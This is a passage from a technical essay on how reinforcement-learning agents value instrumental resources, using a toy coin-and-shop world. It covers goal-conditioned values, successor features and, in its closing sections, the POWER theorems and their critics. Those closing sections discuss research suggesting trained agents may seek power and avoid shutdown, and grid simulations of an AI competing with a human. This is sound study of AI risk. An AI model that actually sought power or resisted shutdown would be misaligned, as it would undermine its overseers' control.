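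Adding a training goal that money can't help with would settle the matter. If that goal is a swim in the river, with a value of 0 at M, then c must be 0, so a must be 1.

| | c | a | Lamp | Friend | Coat, shop refuses coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the four goods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trained on the four goods and the swim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True value of M | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

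To learn where money stops being useful, the learner needs experience of goals that money does not serve. It could not have learned this by buying more goods, however many it bought.

The swim helps only because the description includes whether the shop sells the item. If it included only whether the goal was edible, the swim and the coat would have the same description, and the learner would value M at 0.75 for both. It would also value M at 0.75 for the lamp and the friend.

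The swim does not help with the coat test. Replacing "sold in the shop" with "available for a coin today" would make the estimate fall as soon as the description changed, but something would have to keep the description up to date, as a planner's model does. Otherwise the learner learns of a change only by being refused. Even then, its shared weights give it an advantage over a table. If it keeps practising the swim, which holds c at 0, repeated refusals of a coat bring a down to 0, and M loses its value for medicine and tickets as well.

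### Training on goals that are out of reach

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, reached a similar conclusion with agents that plan by proposing their own intermediate targets. Some of these targets are impossible to reach, and an agent that doesn't detect this makes plans that can't work. In one of their test worlds, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. It can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can't return to a state without one. Likewise, in M, a learner that has earned the coin can no longer reach the park in that episode.

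Relabelling with goals from the same episode teaches an agent mostly about targets it reached. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to estimate how many steps away a target is, using a wider mixture of targets. Half came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the agent's own proposals, including impossible ones. Each time an unreachable target came up in training, the network's estimate of the distance to it rose. They trained agents on 50 layouts and tested them on new ones, repeating the experiment 20 times. Agents with this network based fewer plans on unreachable targets and did better on the new layouts.

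The same method would complete the friend test. The learner takes the friend's company, which it experienced during an episode in the park, and uses it as the goal for a trip to the shop. The trip earns no reward for that goal, so V(M, friend) falls to 0. The learner never has to seek out the friend, but it must have met the friend at least once.

Time spent learning what a coin can't do leaves less time for learning how to use one. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested four strategies for choosing replacement goals. Three solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, but the fourth, which drew goals at random from all past experience, did not. Zhao and colleagues note that training on distant pairs of states and targets takes training away from nearby pairs, which matter most for acting well.

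### Recent evidence on where these functions fail

Later systems still do worse on goals outside their training range. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for robot policies trained only on goals in one quarter of the workspace and tested on all of it. Both a standard method and one with rotational symmetry built into its networks performed worse than when trained on goals everywhere, but the symmetric method did better than the standard one on the unseen goals. Its symmetry lets it treat a goal on the left like a goal on the right, much as "sold in the shop" lets a learner treat a lamp like a coat.

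Relying on similarity can also produce wrong values. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a standard network trained on a maze gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. A network structure better suited to the problem reduced the error. The 0.5 for the friend is the same kind of error, since the coin gets value for that goal because the goal's description resembles those of goals the coin does help with.

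One response, proposed in *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), is to describe a goal by how many steps it takes to reach from each state. In the coin world, the lamp and the coat would then have the same description, because each is one step from M and two from Start. The friend's description would differ, because the friend is one step from P and unreachable from M. The method improved performance on a range of simulated robot tasks. But it gets these step counts by first training a goal-conditioned value function, so a new goal's description is only as good as that function's estimates. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that existing methods all combine the goal's description with the state in the same way, and treats how to combine them as a separate design choice to test.

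Agents can fail to reach even the goals they trained on. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained small networks to reach any square of an eight-by-eight grid from any other. Each of 20 runs had 500 episodes, about eight per goal. Dash then switched off exploration and tested every combination of start and goal. The agents succeeded 44 percent of the time on average, but success rates ranged from 26 to 67 percent across runs that differed only in the random elements of training.

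To see why, Dash drew a map for each goal, with an arrow from every square to the square the agent would enter next. Following the arrows from any start leads to the goal, to a square the agent never leaves, or to a loop. The maps covered 7,760 combinations of training run and goal, including runs on a larger grid and on one with walls. In 17 percent of the combinations, at least three quarters of the squares led to the goal. In 54 percent, at least half of the squares led to a single wrong square or loop, and fewer led to the goal. The average success rate in this second group was 7 percent.

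The squares next to the goal helped predict failure, because an agent starting elsewhere can never reach the goal if none of them leads into it. In the main setting, Dash predicted a success rate below 25 percent whenever half or fewer of these squares led into the goal. This rule caught 93 percent of the goals with success rates that low, and it was right about 92 percent of the goals it flagged.

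Dash held out no goals, so the study doesn't measure transfer, and longer training might have removed many of the failures. Errors in their value estimates caused the agents to get stuck on squares that had no special use. This suggests that an agent that keeps going to a place that doesn't help with its goal has not necessarily learned to treat that place as a resource.

There is also evidence that these functions contain more information than agents normally use. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes how to recover a model of the world from an agent's values for several goals. In the coin world, earning a coin is worth 0.9 for all four goods, and M is the only state worth 1 for all four, so earning a coin must lead to M. The researchers trained an agent to drive a car to four positions in a hilly landscape, recovered a model from its values, and planned with it. They could also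 plan for different kinds of goal, such as reaching a certain speed or climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. This method requires the extra computation of planning, and it works only if the values contain the relevant information. In the coin world, sitting with the friend is worth 0 for all four goods, so we can't work out where it leads from the trained values.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, point out that a learner can't value a goal that combines several rewards by mixing the values it has learned for separate goals. Suppose a coat is worth 0.6 today and a ticket 0.4. M has a stored value of 1 for each, so the weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. But one coin buys only one of them, so M is worth 0.6. The sum is too high because each stored value assumes a different purchase. If the learner commits to buying the coat,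 it can expect one coat and no ticket, and weighting those amounts by today's rewards gives 0.6.

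## Predicting what a policy will obtain: successor features

The learner got the sum for the coat and the ticket right once it separated what a policy would obtain from how much it wanted those things that day. A learner can store its predictions of what each policy would obtain, then fill in how much it wants those things whenever its goal changes. For a coin, it knows what each of its ways of spending the coin would obtain.

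### From places visited to goods obtained

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the original version, the successor representation. It describes a state by the states that tend to follow it. For a policy π, let N^π(s, x) be the discounted number of times the learner can expect to arrive in state x after leaving s. The value of s is then

V^π(s) = Σ_x N^π(s, x) R(x)

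For example, the policy of earning a coin and buying a coat reaches M on the first step from Start and a coat on the second, so N is 1 for M, 0.9 for having a coat and 0 for everything else. When the goal is the coat, Start is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If a parent begins to give praise worth 0.4 for each coin, the same stored numbers immediately give 1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. A plain TD learner would need many trips to learn the new value.

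Such a table needs an entry for every pair of states, which soon becomes impractical. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) replaces the states with features, which are events the learner might care about, such as picking up an object. The paper assumes that the reward on each step is a weighted sum of that step's features, r = φ · w. In the coin world, φ counts the bread, coats, medicine and tickets obtained on that step, so it is (0, 1, 0, 0) when the learner buys a coat. Each weight in w is the reward for obtaining one unit of the corresponding good under today's goal.

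Let Q^π(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of the steps that follow, then

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

E is the average over possible outcomes. Because w is the same on every step, we can move it outside the sum. This leaves ψ^π(s, a), the list of successor features, which gives the expected discounted amount of each feature that the policy will obtain. For a given policy, these amounts don't depend on the current goal.

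The learner can acquire ψ with the TD rule, using features in place of reward:

ψ^π(s, a) ← ψ^π(s, a) + η [ φ + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)) − ψ^π(s, a) ]

Here π(s′) is the action the policy takes next, and the bracket contains a separate prediction error for each feature. The cached value of M passed 0.9 after 22 purchases of any kind, but an agent using successor features learns nothing about coats from buying bread. So it needs 22 purchases of each good, or 88 in all, at the same learning rate.

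The learner also needs the reward weights, w. Someone can give it these weights, or it can fit them to the rewards it receives using ordinary regression. This is much easier than reinforcement learning because it only requires predicting the reward on one step.

### Taking the best of several policies

Successor features for the coat-buying policy tell the learner what that policy would bring, whatever its goal. They don't tell it what to do when it wants a ticket. Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several policies and combine them by generalized policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the learner scores every action under every stored policy, using today's weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

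π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^{π_i}(s, a) · w

The agent chooses again in each state, so it can follow one stored policy part of the way and then switch to another. If the stored predictions are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as the best stored policy from every state, and it can do better than all. If the predictions can be wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy could fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 20ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

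That guarantee compares the learner with its own past policies, which might all be poor. A second one compares it with the best possible policy for the new goal:

Q*(s, a) − Q^GPI(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

The left side is the reward lost by using GPI instead of the optimal policy. On the right, min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from today's weights to the nearest weights whose optimal policy the learner has stored. φ_max is the largest size the features can have on one step, and ε is again the error in the predictions. The factor 2/(1 − γ) grows as the learner looks further ahead, because small mistakes have longer to add up. A learner should therefore do well on a goal if it has already solved a similar one.

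The bound can be very loose. Suppose today's weights are 0.5 for bread and 1 for a coat. The nearest stored goal is the coat alone, at a distance of 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 20 × 0.5 = 10, even though nobody can earn more than 1. The actual loss is 0, because buying the coat is still best. The distance would have to be below 0.05 for the bound to rule out even earning nothing.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extended the guarantee to rewards that no weighting of the features can match. It adds a term to the bound for the largest gap, on any step, between the true reward and a stand-in reward that some weighting of the features can match. For the lamp, this gap is 1 even if the shop has always sold lamps, because none of the four features counts them. The bound then allows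 a loss of 20, which is too large to guarantee anything.

In experiments, the method did far better than the bounds guarantee. In the 2017 paper's main test, an agent had to reach a goal region in a simulated space of four rooms and could pick up three classes of object on the way. Every 20,000 steps, each class got a new reward between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Across 250 such tasks, the successor-feature agents earned more than twice as much reward per task as another method that also reused old policies. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

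The 2018 paper moved the problem to a three-dimensional room full of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw only through first-person images. After training on a few base tasks, the agent did well almost immediately on new tasks that assigned different rewards to the four kinds of object. It did so even when it had to avoid some objects, though it had received only positive rewards in training. Agents that learned each new task by ordinary reinforcement learning took far longer, but in some tasks they eventually did as well or better. A version that also learned a specialized policy for each new task had the advantages of both.

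### The three tests

Suppose the learner in the coin world has stored four policies, one for buying each good, and has learned their successor features exactly. In M, the coat policy's list is (0, 1, 0, 0), and each of the other lists likewise has a 1 for the good its policy buys and 0s elsewhere. The learner estimates M's value as the highest value that any of the four policies gives.

| Today's goal | Weights on bread, coat, medicine, ticket | Value of M under each policy, in the same order | Highest | True value |
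|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread worth 0.5, coat worth 1 | 0.5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The friend's company | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coat, shop no longer takes coins | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner can handle the new mixture of bread and coat, or any other weighting of the four goods, without any practice.

The learner gets the lamp wrong because it has no memory of a coin turning into a lamp. Its 0 for the friend is correct, but also comes from this lack of experience. It gives the park 0 as well, so when it wants company it has no reason to prefer any route from Start. If it chooses at random, it finds the friend one time in three. The goal-blind learner does worse because it fetches a coin.

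This learner values a coin only for what remembered ways of spending it would obtain, weighted by what the learner wants now. If all its desires fade, every weight in w becomes zero and the coin is worth nothing. Mill's lover of money, whose attachment grows as other desires fade, can't be a learner of this kind unless holding money has itself become a feature with positive weight in w.

Successor features also avoid the selection effect that made the field's cached value match the coin's, because the field's list is (1, 0, 0, 0) however often the learner goes there. A learner that must leave Start before it knows its goal can work out the best value of M and of the field for each of the four goals, then average over the goals. This gives 1 for M and 0.25 for the field. The learner has to average last, because if it averages the weights first, every good is worth 0.25 and M comes out no better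 than the field.

After the shop closes, this learner still expects coins to buy goods because it recorded what they bought under the old rules. Carvalho and colleagues trace the weakness to the successor representation itself, which adds up the consequences of many steps without recording which step led where, so there is no single entry to correct. The goal-blind learner needed 14 refusals to bring its estimate for M below 0.25 for every goal at once, but this learner needs 14 for each good.

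Barreto and colleagues suggest in their 2017 paper that the weights might represent availability as well as desire. If the learner hears that the shop has closed, it could set the weight on coats to 0, which correctly makes M worth 0. This fails for bread, because a weight of 0 would also make the free bread in the field worth 0. The learner would need separate features for bread from the shop and bread from the field, and it would have to know in advance that the difference would matter.

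### What would make the lamp worth a coin?

Adding a fifth feature that counts lamps isn't enough. The learner can now express the goal, with a weight of 1 on lamps, but none of its four policies buys a lamp, so it predicts zero lamps for all of them. Barreto and colleagues give a starker example in which all the training tasks punish the agent for touching objects. The rewards from these tasks can be combined to represent any task in the room, including ones that reward collecting objects. But the best policy in every training task is to stand still, so the learned policies are little help when the task is to collect objects.

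Suppose the learner has bought lamps by accident often enough to learn what buying one yields. GPI scores each action as if the learner will take it and then follow a stored policy, so it looks only one action beyond those policies. When the goal is a lamp, "buy a lamp" scores 1 in the shop, and the learner buys one. At Start, "earn a coin" scores 0 because the stored policies would spend the coin on bread, a coat, medicine or a ticket. The learner would therefore buy a lamp if it happened to be in the shop with a coin, but it has no reason to earn the coin.

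Adding a fifth policy that buys at random solves this problem. With five goods on sale, it buys a lamp a fifth of the time, so under this policy M has a value of 0.2 when the goal is a lamp, and earning a coin has a value of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The field and the park score 0, so the learner earns the coin and goes to the shop, where buying the lamp scores 1. Its return from Start is the full 0.9. The learner undervalued the coin but still chose correctly, and it did better than any of its stored policies would have. The random policy also does no harm when the goal is something else. If the goal is a coat, for example, the coat policy's value of 1 is higher than the random policy's 0.2, so the learner follows the coat policy.

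This becomes less reliable as the shop stocks more goods. With a hundred goods, earning a coin scores only 0.009 for lamps under the random buyer's policy, so an error of 0.01 in the learner's predictions for the field or the park could outweigh it.

The learner could also use broader features. Suppose it has a feature for "bought something", which every stored policy obtains, and someone tells it that a lamp is something one buys. If it gives that feature a weight of 1, M is immediately worth 1. But every purchase is also worth 1, so the learner goes to the shop and can't tell which good to buy. If it instead fits the weight to rewards after trying each of the five goods once, only one purchase in five is rewarded and the weight is 0.2. The learner can use the coarse feature to decide to get the coin, based on past purchases, and a separate lamp feature to decide what to buy with it.

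Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, removed the fixed list of policies. Their network represents a policy by the weights z for which it would be best, and outputs that policy's successor features ψ(s, a, z). The learner then multiplies these by today's weights w. If it sets z equal to w, the network works like a goal-conditioned value function. If it tries each training goal as z and takes the best result, it performs GPI. It can also do both, or use policies for goals it has never had.

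Because z is separate from w, any step the learner takes during training can improve its predictions for any z. For the lamp-seeking policy, the learning rule uses whichever purchase in M scores best on lamps, even if the learner actually buys something else. If the learner has bought lamps by accident, that purchase scores 1, and the rule passes 0.9 back to earning a coin. The learner can thus learn how a lamp-seeker would behave without ever having sought a lamp, as long as it has a feature for lamps and some experience of buying one.

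Borsa and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a traveller who has just arrived in a city. She knows where to get the best coffee and the best food, and for a small penalty she can look around for places that serve both. Training covers only days when she wants coffee alone or food alone, so neither stored policy includes looking around. If she wants both equally, with a weight of 0.71 on each, the coffee place is worth 0.71, while a place that serves both equally well would be worth 1 minus the search penalty. GPI over the two stored policies misses this option because, under either policy, she would still go to the usual place after looking around, so searching appears only to reduce her reward. Earning a coin looked pointless to the lamp-seeker for the same reason. The universal version, trained on randomly chosen values of z, quickly came close to the best possible performance across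 the range of tastes.

In a three-dimensional room like the one above, agents with universal successor features also did considerably better on unseen tasks than those with ordinary goal-conditioned value functions. Using the predictions for the four training policies worked better than using only the network's prediction for the new goal's own policy. Adding that prediction to the four sometimes made results worse, particularly in tasks with negative rewards, probably because it was inaccurate and GPI picks whatever scores highest. When Borsa and colleagues drew z from a wider range in training, the network learned more about the policies for new goals without the agent trying them out, and using its prediction alone worked almost as well as using the four.

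Another remedy is to treat the coin as a temporary goal. Carvalho and colleagues describe the option keyboard, a method in which the weights can change from state to state. If "holding a coin" is a feature and the learner has a policy for getting one, it can put its weight on coins at Start and on lamps in M. The learner would then value money on the way to the shop but not after arriving. But something has to set the weights in each state, and when the goal is a lamp, it has to work out that the learner needs coins first.

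### Who chooses the features?

The features determine which goals the learner can express, so successful transfer depends heavily on the designer's choice of features. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot arm trained on reaching four target positions and then improved at reaching eight others on which it had never trained. The designer had chosen the arm's distances to all twelve targets as its features, so the agent had been predicting its distances to the eight test targets throughout training, even though reaching them was a new task.

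Carvalho and colleagues report that in most work people design the features by hand. Learning them is hard because ψ predicts sums of features, so its target changes whenever the features do. Barreto and colleagues found this unstable in practice, so they used the rewards of the training tasks as the features. Each entry of ψ then becomes an ordinary value, such as the reward the bread policy would obtain if the goal were a coat. In the coin world, this method gives the four goods as features again and leaves out the lamp and the friend.

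Features that can't express a task's rewards don't always hurt performance much. Barreto and colleagues retrained their agent on tasks that didn't distinguish between the third and fourth types of object (hats and balloons, for example), so it could express only goals that rewarded both equally. On tasks that rewarded them differently, performance dropped in some cases, but generally not by much. An agent that collects the wrong object in a crowded room can still collect the right one afterwards, unlike a shopper who has spent their only coin on the wrong item.

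The choice of policies matters as much. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, point out that matching the best policy in a set has little value if the whole set is weak. They prove that one policy per feature can be enough to collect the greatest possible total reward for every weighting of the features, as long as each policy gets its own feature and none of the others. They train each policy by rewarding its feature and punishing the rest. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. It also ignores discounting, so it doesn't show how quickly the learner gets its reward.

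In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019), Grimm, Higgins and colleagues trained agents to learn both features and policies without any reward from the environment. The features were aspects of the world that can change independently, such as an object's position and colour. With k features divided into m levels each, km policies are enough to reach at least (m + 1)^k goals. For example, 30 policies would cover 1,331 goals if there were three features with ten levels each. The result excludes tasks like cooking, in which the order of the steps matters. It also fits money badly, because a shopper who spends their only coin on a coat can't then buy a ticket, whereas an agent that moves an object can still recolour it.

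*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the full range of feature totals that any policy could achieve from a state, so it doesn't have to choose particular policies. For M, this range has a corner for each good, with mixtures of purchases in between, and it gains a corner when lamps become available. This is perhaps the most complete description of what a coin is good for, but the method needs an accurate model of the world and doesn't scale to large, unknown environments.

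### Learning before there are any goals

Much recent work has agents explore without any reward, so that designers needn't guess which goals will come later. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines the aim as an agent that can act well as soon as someone specifies a reward, with no further learning or planning. In the usual method, as described in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the agent draws random sets of weights over its features, treats each set as a goal, and learns a policy for it. When the agent is later given a real goal, it fits the weights to a sample of rewards by least squares. If the features can express the reward exactly, the fit recovers it, and a fully trained agent already has the optimal policy.

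These agents still depend on their features, which they usually learn from the structure of the world. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists several techniques, including compressing observations so that a network can reconstruct them, and predicting what comes next. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) argues for a simple form of prediction. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asked which features work best when the later goals need not be weighted sums of them. He proved that the same features are optimal for three kinds of goal: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards placed everywhere, and collecting random rewards in a few scattered places. The proof assumes that the learner's new policies stay close to an existing policy.

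In the coin world, an agent with enough free exploration and good features would pass the friend test, because sitting in the park would be among the outcomes it had learned to reach. It would also pass the lamp test if the shop sold lamps during exploration, but it would have no record of lamps that arrived later. Training without rewards therefore helps an agent pursue new goals when it has already experienced the relevant outcomes.

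Closing the shop, by contrast, changes the rules of the world. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines these agents for a single world with fixed rules, so their predictions go out of date when the rules change. In *Robust Successor Features* (2026), Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues try to cover changes in the rules as well. They use weights to describe the rules too, as a mixture of basic patterns of what leads to what, so that a learner can combine new rules with new rewards. On unseen combinations in a grid world, their agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 percent, against 86.7 percent for universal successor features. The same architecture reached 91.3 percent when trained with varied rules but a fixed reward, and 86.8 percent with varied rewards but fixed rules.

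Even this learner could mishandle the closed shop. When it evaluates an old policy under new rules, it applies the new rules only to the first step and the old ones after that. Suppose it knows that the shop has stopped taking coins. In M, the first step is the purchase, so it correctly gives the coin a value of 0. At Start, the first step is earning the coin, which still works, and the predictions for later steps date from when the shop was open. Earning the coin therefore scores 0.9 and GPI chooses it, even though the learner will value the coin at 0 once it has it. Nikulski and colleagues' guarantee includes a penalty for this mismatch between rules, which disappears only as the rules behind the stored predictions approach the current ones. If its training had included days when the shop was closed, the learner could avoid the mistake by using only the predictions made for a closed shop.

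## Averaging value over all goals: the POWER theorems and their critics

A learner stores cached values, goal-conditioned functions and successor features. A separate body of theory leaves out the learner and concerns how useful a state would be to an agent that always acts optimally, averaged over the goals it might have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines this average precisely and proves theorems about it, in response to a dispute about advanced AI. Some researchers expect almost any highly capable agent to seek resources and power, because these help with almost any objective. Others think this worry projects human instincts onto machines. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and gives money as an example.

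### From average value to POWER

Let V*_R(s, γ) be the value of state s under the best policy for the reward function R, and let D be a distribution over reward functions. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

E is the average over D. In this convention, the value of a state includes R(s), the reward for already being there. The formula subtracts this reward because the agent has no control over it. The remaining rewards are at least one step away, and dividing by γ cancels the discount for that step. The factor 1 − γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

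Suppose an agent can never leave its current state, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Its average optimal value is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although the agent has no more control in the second case. Its POWER is 0.5 in both cases. If the agent can instead settle in its current state or one other, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random rewards.

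To apply this to the coin world, suppose a purchase doesn't end the episode. The learner keeps what it got and receives a reward of 1 on every later step if that was its goal. POWER over the four training goals then matches the averages in the original table, including 1 for M.

If each of the five possible endings (the four goods and the friend's company) gets its own random reward between 0 and 1, M's POWER is 0.8, the expected value of the largest of four rewards. The field and the park have a POWER of 0.5 each. If the shop adds lamps, M's POWER rises only to 0.83, since each further good adds less than the last.

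Holding a coat also has a POWER of 0.5, because the learner can't exchange it. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. If the shop gave full refunds, the POWER of holding a coin and the POWER of holding a coat could therefore differ by at most 0.1. Much of the coin's advantage in POWER comes from the fact that spending it is irreversible.

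### The "more options" theorem

A state's POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible goal is the friend's company, the park has more POWER than the coin. For a more general result, Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning a set of rewards among the states.

Suppose the friend's company is worth 5, a coat 2 and each other good 1, so the park is better than M. Swapping the rewards for the friend and the coat makes M better than the park. The same swap turns any set of rewards that favours the park into one that favours M, and it never turns two different sets into the same one. So among all the reassignments, at least as many favour M as favour the park.

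M can also have strictly more POWER than the park. Suppose one of the coin world's nine states (Start, M, the field, the park and the five endings) has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. M has more POWER when the reward is on any of the four goods, and the park has more when it is on the friend. In the other four cases, both have a POWER of 0.

The general theorem compares the options at two states, where an option is a list of how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state, much like Dayan's successor representation. If one state's options include a relabelled copy of the other's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. "Most" means that, among the reassignments of any given distribution, at least as many give the first state more POWER as give the second more. Under further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward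 functions.

An action that leads to more POWER can still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The same thing happens if a short road leads to a shop with two goods, and a longer road leads to a market with those two and one more. The longer walk is worthwhile only if the third good is the best.

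The paper conjectures that optimal policies accumulate resources when γ is close to 1, but none of these theorems shows this. The theorems also don't imply that agents will hoard. If the learner in M could also keep its coin forever, with an independent random reward for doing so, keeping it would be best for only one reward function in five, so an optimal agent would usually spend it. Mill's lover of money, who would rather have money than use it, is an exception under this theory.

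### How the ranking depends on the goals

Suppose the goal is the friend's company with probability q, and otherwise one of the four goods, each equally likely. M is worth 1 when the goal is a good and 0 when it is the friend's company, so its average value is 1 − q.

| Probability q that the goal is the friend | M (coin) | F (field) | P (park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
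| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The coin is always four times as useful as the field, but once q passes 0.5 the park is more useful than the coin. This is consistent with the theorem because, at q = 0.8, moving the most common goal from the friend to any one of the goods would raise M to 0.95, so the coin is more useful than the park in four of the five possible arrangements. But a learner faces only one distribution of goals, and the coin's usefulness under the others doesn't help it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

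POWER also differs from anything the learner has stored. It assumes the best policy for each goal, so a coin can have a POWER of 1 for a learner that has never seen one. A cached value instead averages over the goals the learner had when it visited a state, and over what it did there.

In the paper's appendix, Turner and his co-authors note that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win. To bring the definition closer to real learners, they define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, there are five final states, but the agent is extremely unlikely to discover how to reach two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 if it can reach three of the states and 0.83 if it can reach all five.

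On this version, a coin's POWER depends on how well the learner can spend it. If five goods, including the lamp, are equally likely goals, M has a POWER of 1 for a perfect shopper, 0.8 for one that never buys lamps, and 0.2 for one that buys at random.

### Goals that survive training

Perfect agents with randomly assigned goals are very different from the agents people train. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the results to decision-making procedures that need not be optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them toward different outcomes. He notes that useful ways of training AI often have this property. He also proves that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking.

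Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals and then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. Their result concerns shutdown, but the idea of training-compatible goals also applies to coins.

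Training in the coin world leaves open the size of c, the reward for the coin itself. A learner whose c is above 0.9 fetches a coin even when it wants the friend's company. This happens 55 percent of the time if c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, but 10 percent of the time if the range is 0 to 1. Predicting what the learner will do therefore requires knowing both which goals are compatible with training and how likely training is to produce each of them.

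### POWER on a grid

Edouard Harris computed POWER for simulated agents in a three-part series on the forum LessWrong. The agents move one square at a time or stay where they are, and each square has a random reward between 0 and 1. Value iteration finds the best policy for each set of rewards, and POWER is the normalized average of the value of those policies over many sets.

On a three-by-three grid, the agent has more POWER in the centre than in a corner, because every square is within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart. In a maze, which squares have the most POWER depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, it is concentrated in a few squares near the middle of the maze. Foresight also matters in the coin world, where Start's POWER over the four goods equals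 γ, so a short-sighted learner gains almost nothing by earning a coin first.

The later posts add a second agent, with one agent representing a human and the other a more powerful AI. When their final goals were independent, the agents tended to compete for useful positions. Harris reports in the third post that forbidding them from occupying the same square made this competition stronger. These grids contain no money, but a coin could cause the same conflict. If one learner wants a coat, another wants medicine and there is only one coin, both need the coin even though they want different goods. Harris accepts that the setting is a useful model of the limiting case, but not of the transition to it.

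### Can we always say which option gives more power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether the idea holds outside reinforcement learning. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility over final outcomes. Its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences ruled out and almost no chance that it is indifferent to everything. He compares situations by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) they offer. For example, a shopper who can buy either bread or a coat also has the lottery of tossing a coin to choose between them.

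| How the more powerful situation compares | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and some more | More likely than not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain |
| It offers all the other's lotteries and some more, after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | More likely than not |

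The coin and the field fit the first row, because the shop sells bread and three other goods. If no two goods are worth the same, an agent is indifferent between M and the field only when bread is the best of the four, and otherwise prefers M. If it breaks ties with equal odds, it picks M seven times in eight overall.

Tarsney suggests that money could fit the second row if it improves an agent's chances whatever the agent's goal, though he grants that this idealizes money considerably. The coin world's coin doesn't qualify, because it doesn't help the agent get the friend's company. M and the park can be compared only by relabelling outcomes. Ties aside, each of the five endings is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent prefers M four times in five.

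The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would give something up or take a risk to gain power. For example, suppose each of the four goods is equally likely to be the learner's goal, and the learner must choose between the field, worth 0.25, and a gamble that gives it either a coin or nothing. It should take the gamble if the chance of getting nothing is below 75 percent.

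But many options can't be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose the shop offers two vouchers, each giving the holder one of the four goods at random. The first lets the holder rule out one good, and the other three are equally likely. The second lets the holder pick a favourite, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each.

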